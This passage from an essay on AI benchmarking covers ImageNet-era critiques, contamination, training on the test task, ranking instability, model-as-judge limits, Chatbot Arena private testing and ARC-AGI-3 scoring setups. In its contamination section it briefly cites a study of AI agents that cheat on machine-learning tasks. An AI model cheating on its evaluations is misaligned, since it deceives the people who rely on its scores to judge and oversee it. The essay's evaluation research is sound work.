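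A simpler explanation for the decline may be that the older methods performed worse. AlexNet clearly beat the hand-designed systems in a contest that their own makers had entered. On tabular data, where neural networks had no such lead, boosted trees stayed in wide use and still ranked near the top of TabArena in 2025. Methods seem to have stayed in use where they kept winning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmarks favour deep learning whatever the problem.

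From their experiment with ImageNot, Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a dataset quite different from ImageNet could have led researchers to the same designs, so ImageNet's peculiarities, such as its dog breeds, probably didn't shape which designs the field chose. But all nine designs they compared were neural networks, and ImageNot, like ImageNet, has a million training images and is scored only on accuracy. The experiment can't show what researchers would have built if the standard test had used few examples, or had measured energy use or how easily a model can be explained.

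That part of Koch and Peterson's argument holds up best. The 1999 MNIST table, for example, did not list reading speed. A method that is slightly less accurate but needs much less computation, or is much easier to explain, cannot come first on such a list.

### A finite test of general ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to the claims people based on benchmark scores in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum said to contain everything in the world. Its rooms have names such as "The Carrot Room", and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

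Raji and colleagues start from the common task framework that DARPA used for speech recognition in the 1980s. Those tests covered a narrow, practical task, so researchers could ask whether the recordings resembled the speech a machine would have to handle. ImageNet's makers presented it in 2009 as the most comprehensive coverage of "the image world", and others cited rising scores as progress towards general AI. GLUE, a set of language tasks, was meant to test general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that any dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual", and that the makers of ImageNet and GLUE had mostly put together what was easily available, without a theory of the ability they wanted to test.

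A finite test can still be informative, just as a driving test helps an examiner judge how a person will drive on other roads. The more serious problem is that nobody has defined the full range of visual tasks from which ImageNet would be a fair sample. Models with the same ImageNet score can therefore perform very differently on other tests, as CLIP and a ResNet did on ObjectNet. Raji and colleagues do not reject benchmarks, and their criticism does not apply to the claim that one network classifies ImageNet's pictures better than another.

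Researchers using the small tabular datasets in the UCI repository settled on a few favourites, such as Iris. Kiri Wagstaff remarked that "legions" of researchers had pursued the best iris or mushroom classifier with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

### Who can afford to compete

A benchmark that is easy to download can still take a lot of computing time to use. For the blurring study, Yang and colleagues trained 15 networks on three versions of the images, three times each, for a total of 135 training runs. Each run took one to seven days on a machine with up to six graphics processors. On a single such machine, the study would have taken between 135 and 945 days, and it tested only existing designs.

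The last university to win the ImageNet contest without a company as a partner was the University of Toronto in 2012. This is weak evidence about cost, since companies were also hiring many of the best researchers. But in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt is also persuaded by the charge that benchmarks give large technology companies a structural advantage.

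Small benchmarks reduce the problem somewhat. Hardt mentions the folklore that researchers found some of the best ImageNet designs by first trying them on CIFAR-10, which takes far less computing power to train on. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. A group with one graphics processor can run those first tests, though it may need a richer partner to show that the idea works at full size.

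### The defence from openness

Raji and colleagues cite the statistician David Donoho, whose 2017 description of the common task framework includes a referee who scores every entry. The referee doesn't need to know anything about the competitors, so an unknown researcher with a good method can beat a famous laboratory.

For example, the Netflix Prize, which began in 2006, offered $1 million for better predictions of customers' film ratings, and 5,169 teams entered. A contestant using the pseudonym Simon Funk popularised matrix factorization, which describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed the method for films as early as 1998, but did not see that it beat the usual methods until the leaderboard results came in.

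Neural networks benefited in the same way. In *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an Understanding AI writer recalls a 2008 Princeton course that treated them as a backwater. Four years later, AlexNet's win changed many researchers' minds. Peer review alone would probably have taken longer, because reviewers who preferred other methods could have kept asking for more evidence.

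This is a strong answer to the charge that benchmarks protect established ideas, since in 2012 a benchmark helped overturn them. It also answers the complaint that researchers could not check one another's results. It is a weaker answer to Koch and Peterson, because an outsider can win only by scoring well on the benchmark's metric, which has mostly been accuracy. It does not address Raji and colleagues' objection, because even a fair and open contest on ImageNet measures only performance on ImageNet.

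Hardt lists biased data, exploited annotators and narrow research goals among the criticisms of benchmarks, and writes, "All of this is true." He still defends benchmarks because they produced rankings that held up on other data. That is a reason to keep using them, but it does not address the harm to the people in the photographs or the workers who sorted the images.

Openness makes the consent problem worse, because the free copying that lets outsiders take part also spreads personal data beyond anyone's control. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers in its contest data, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some customers by matching their ratings with reviews they had posted publicly on IMDb. Customers sued, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry, and Netflix cancelled its plans for a second contest.

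## Which lessons hold for language models, 2020 to 2026

The older benchmarks ranked models well when everyone trained on the same data, the models did one task, and each test example had a known answer. Language models rarely meet all of these conditions. Companies train them on huge, mostly secret collections of text, and people use the same model for almost any task, including tasks with no single right answer. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt blames these changes for what he calls a crisis of benchmarking.

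Much of the early competition was over MMLU, a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions from 2020. Chief executives quoted their company's MMLU score to shareholders. For a model that gets 80% right, the margin of error on that many questions is about 0.7 percentage points, so the luck of which questions were chosen matters little.

### Test questions in the training data

A language model's training data may include the test questions, or even the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Vasudevan and colleagues could search ImageNet's training set for copies of its validation images because the training set was public. Outsiders usually can't search a language model's training data this way.

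Contamination can also be hard for developers to find in their own data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that cheat on machine-learning tasks, reviews how contamination happens. Some training datasets contain direct copies of popular tests. Software that searches for matching text can miss paraphrased questions and datasets derived from a benchmark.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check for overlap between training and test data. The team compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, nearly five million pairs, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. But a check like this covers only the data a team adds. If the team starts from a model that someone else trained, that model's training data may already have included the test items.

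### Practising on the test's kind of task

A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test questions if its developers train it on many questions of the same kind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) do not regard this as cheating. In late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention practices of this sort, such as adding questions with good answers to the general training text or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

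The three researchers tested 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared models from before and after November 2023. Some models had used far more computing power than others, so they allowed for this by fitting

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c is the value of log C above which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power.

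They then gave every model the same further training, or fine-tuning, before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage | After the same practice for all |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The remaining half-point differences were not statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned only the older models and compared them with the unmodified versions. The fine-tuned versions led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had led the older ones. When the researchers fine-tuned both groups, the leads disappeared again.

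Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the MMLU gap. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models did about equally well when the researchers took the answer to which a model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When they listed the same answers beside letters and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the lead fell below one point without the letters. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

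The same practice brought three model families to about the same level. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Meta's Llama 2 and the research family Pythia at equal computing power, and every Pythia model scored no better than guessing on the two benchmarks.

Models were still improving. Llama 3 8B scored about the same as Llama 2 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters and costs much more to run. But by the researchers' measure, the practice removed about five-sixths of the apparent progress since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of computing power.

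Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects in 36 chat models and on five harder benchmarks. All the models are much weaker than those of late 2026, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a model unless they can fine-tune it, which rules out many commercial ones. Someone who wants to use a model as it is may not care whether its skill came from practice. The adjusted scores are more useful to people who will train a model further for their own task or who want to know which training method is better.

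### Tasks as voters

A benchmark with many tasks has to combine many rankings into one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others use only the order of the models on each task, often by calculating a win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins across all tasks and opponents.

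Suppose a benchmark has five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them, so A comes first with a win rate of 60%. Then someone enters model C, which is worse than B on every task but better than A on the last two:

| Model | Place on tasks 1 to 3 | Place on tasks 4 and 5 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 3/5 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 2/5 = 40% | 7/10 = 70% |
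| C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2/10 = 20% |

B now comes first, although A's and B's scores have not changed on any task. Demšar's average ranks would also put B first, because A's would go from 1.4 to 1.8 while B's stayed at 1.6. C's results show that A is weak on the last two tasks. But the order of A and B should not depend on whether anyone entered C, and a company could enter a weak model to change that order.

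No other way of combining the rankings avoids every such problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no voting rule can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no single task may determine the result, and a model that beats another on every task must rank above it. The order of two models must also depend only on how the tasks rank those two, a condition that win rates violate.

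Arrow's theorem does not cover averages of scores, but they have a related weakness, which is that random label noise reduces a task's weight in the average. Suppose model A leads model B by 10 points on one task and trails by 6 on another, so A's average is 2 points higher. If half of the first task's labels are replaced with random ones, A's expected lead there shrinks to 5 points. A is still better on that task, but its average is now half a point lower than B's.

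Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could reorder 18 real benchmarks. Their diversity score is 0 if all tasks rank the models in the same order and about 1 if the orders are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the combination of label noise, or of added weak models, that changed the final ranking most. These are three of the seven benchmarks that average scores:

| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped | Largest move, as a share of the table |
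|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs that swapped across the benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 across the eleven that use win rates. The researchers also split ImageNet's classes at random into 20 "tasks". These tasks ranked networks in nearly the same order, and the combined ranking was very stable. A benchmark that covers many different abilities therefore tends to have an unstable overall ranking.

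These are worst cases, and the search could replace up to about 99% of a task's labels, so ordinary changes should have less effect. But even when the search had to leave at least half of every task's labels intact, it could move an OpenLLM model by 45% of the ranking.

Developers can also influence a benchmark's ranking by training on some of its tasks. *How Hard is it to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that choosing which datasets to train on so that a given model comes first corresponds to "shift bribery", a known problem in voting theory.

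### Models as judges

Many chatbot answers can't be checked against an answer key, and expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have one language model grade another. These judges tend to favour their own answers, long answers and answers with lists.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even an accurate judge can put models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 are right. Model X gets those 80 right and five more, and model Y gets the 80 right and ten more. X disagrees with the judge only on its five extra right answers, so it scores 95. Y disagrees on ten and scores 90, although it is the better model. When the researchers used Llama 3 70B's MMLU answers, 79% of which were right, as the key for ten leading models, the order changed considerably.

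A small number of human grades can correct the bias:

corrected score = judge's average grade on many answers + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on a small sample

The correction has its own margin of error, which depends on the size of the human sample. Dorner and colleagues prove that the share of human labels saved is at most ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human grades and the judge's grades, even with the best version of this method and unlimited grades from the judge. If the judge grades correctly no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most one half.

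A judge's rate of agreement with human grades is a poor guide to how many human labels it can save. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and two judges each agree with the human grades 90% of the time. The first rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Its squared correlation with the human grades (ρ²) is 0.44, so it can save at most 44% of the human labels. The second accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, and it can save only about 20%.

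In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, judges that gave right-or-wrong verdicts could save more than half the labels only when they were leading models grading the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings can also exceed half when grading is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades might save up to three-quarters of the labels. Judges are therefore most useful for evaluating cheap or older models, and least useful for a new model that may be better than any available judge.

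### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023, ranks models using people's votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better reply. The site turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and published only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

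Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, as with Baidu's repeated submissions to ImageNet. In one demonstration, two identical copies of a model received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so its standard error was about 11 points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with that standard error, the best rating would be about 22 points too high on average.

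The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differed in quality, but their paper gives the gain as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 for ten in another. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator LMArena, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It also denied favouring anyone and said any company could test as many versions as the site had room for.

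LMArena is right that new votes remove the luck from a published rating, and that some of the simulated gain would come from choosing a better model. But new votes can't correct for choosing the version that best suits the site's visitors. Companies also receive visitors' requests, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the judge, so the result may not hold for the Arena itself.

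Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. LMArena instead said it would mark a rating as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than ten versions at once.

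### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial what the goal is and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By comparison, researchers took about 18 years to get from the first results on MNIST to an error of 0.23%.

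The 100% came from a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference for an earlier version of the model. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score (EconoTimes, 2026).

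Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for three companies' models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A table that mixed the two setups could put Gemini 4 Argon above Claude Fable 5.2, even though Gemini scores more than 30 points lower on the standard setup. The OpenAI and Google models both score close to the maximum on the adapted setup, so the difference between them is barely visible there.

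The standard setup is the same for every company's model, so it is better for ranking them. The adapted setup better shows what a model can do with software built for it. Reasoning time also affects scores on the standard setup, where GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 98.4% at both effort levels.

### Hidden tests, new questions and margins of error

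Keeping test questions secret is the most direct protection against contamination. ARC Prize scored the models above on games it does not publish. It also runs contests on Kaggle, where the winning programs can work without an internet connection. In the 2026 contest for the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the best program solved 91.25% of a private test, according to Faisal, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Entrants could not have memorised those answers, so the gain is good evidence of progress on puzzles of this kind.

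Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar tasks, though. The experiment with ARC and HellaSwag suggests that newer models would have kept most of their lead on MMLU even if its questions had been secret, as long as everyone knew the format. Giving all the models the same training on such tasks before comparing them corrects for this, but outsiders can only do so when they are able to train the models.

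New questions also prevent memorisation and can keep a test hard. Chatbot Arena gets new ones from its visitors every day. The ARC Prize Foundation replaces the whole benchmark. With ARC-AGI-2 nearly saturated, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Replacement makes scores harder to compare over time, as with the maintained tabular benchmarks.

Another approach is to collect questions that the current best model gets wrong, train new models on them and repeat. Hardt's group proved that progress on these "dynamic benchmarks" can stall after a few rounds, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Selecting questions that good models get wrong also tends to pick out those with wrong answers in the key, as happened with ImageNet-Hard.

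Margins of error are easy to report and would prevent some false claims. The two identical models on Chatbot Arena had overlapping margins, so a careful reader would not have ranked one above the other. But those margins reflect only random variation in the votes. They would be just as narrow for a model that was the best of 27 private versions, or one that had been trained on the Arena's own data. They also don't measure whether the order depends on a few tasks, which Oh tested by removing tasks from ten leaderboards. To judge a small lead, a reader would also need to know how many versions the company tested, what setup it used and how each model did on each task.
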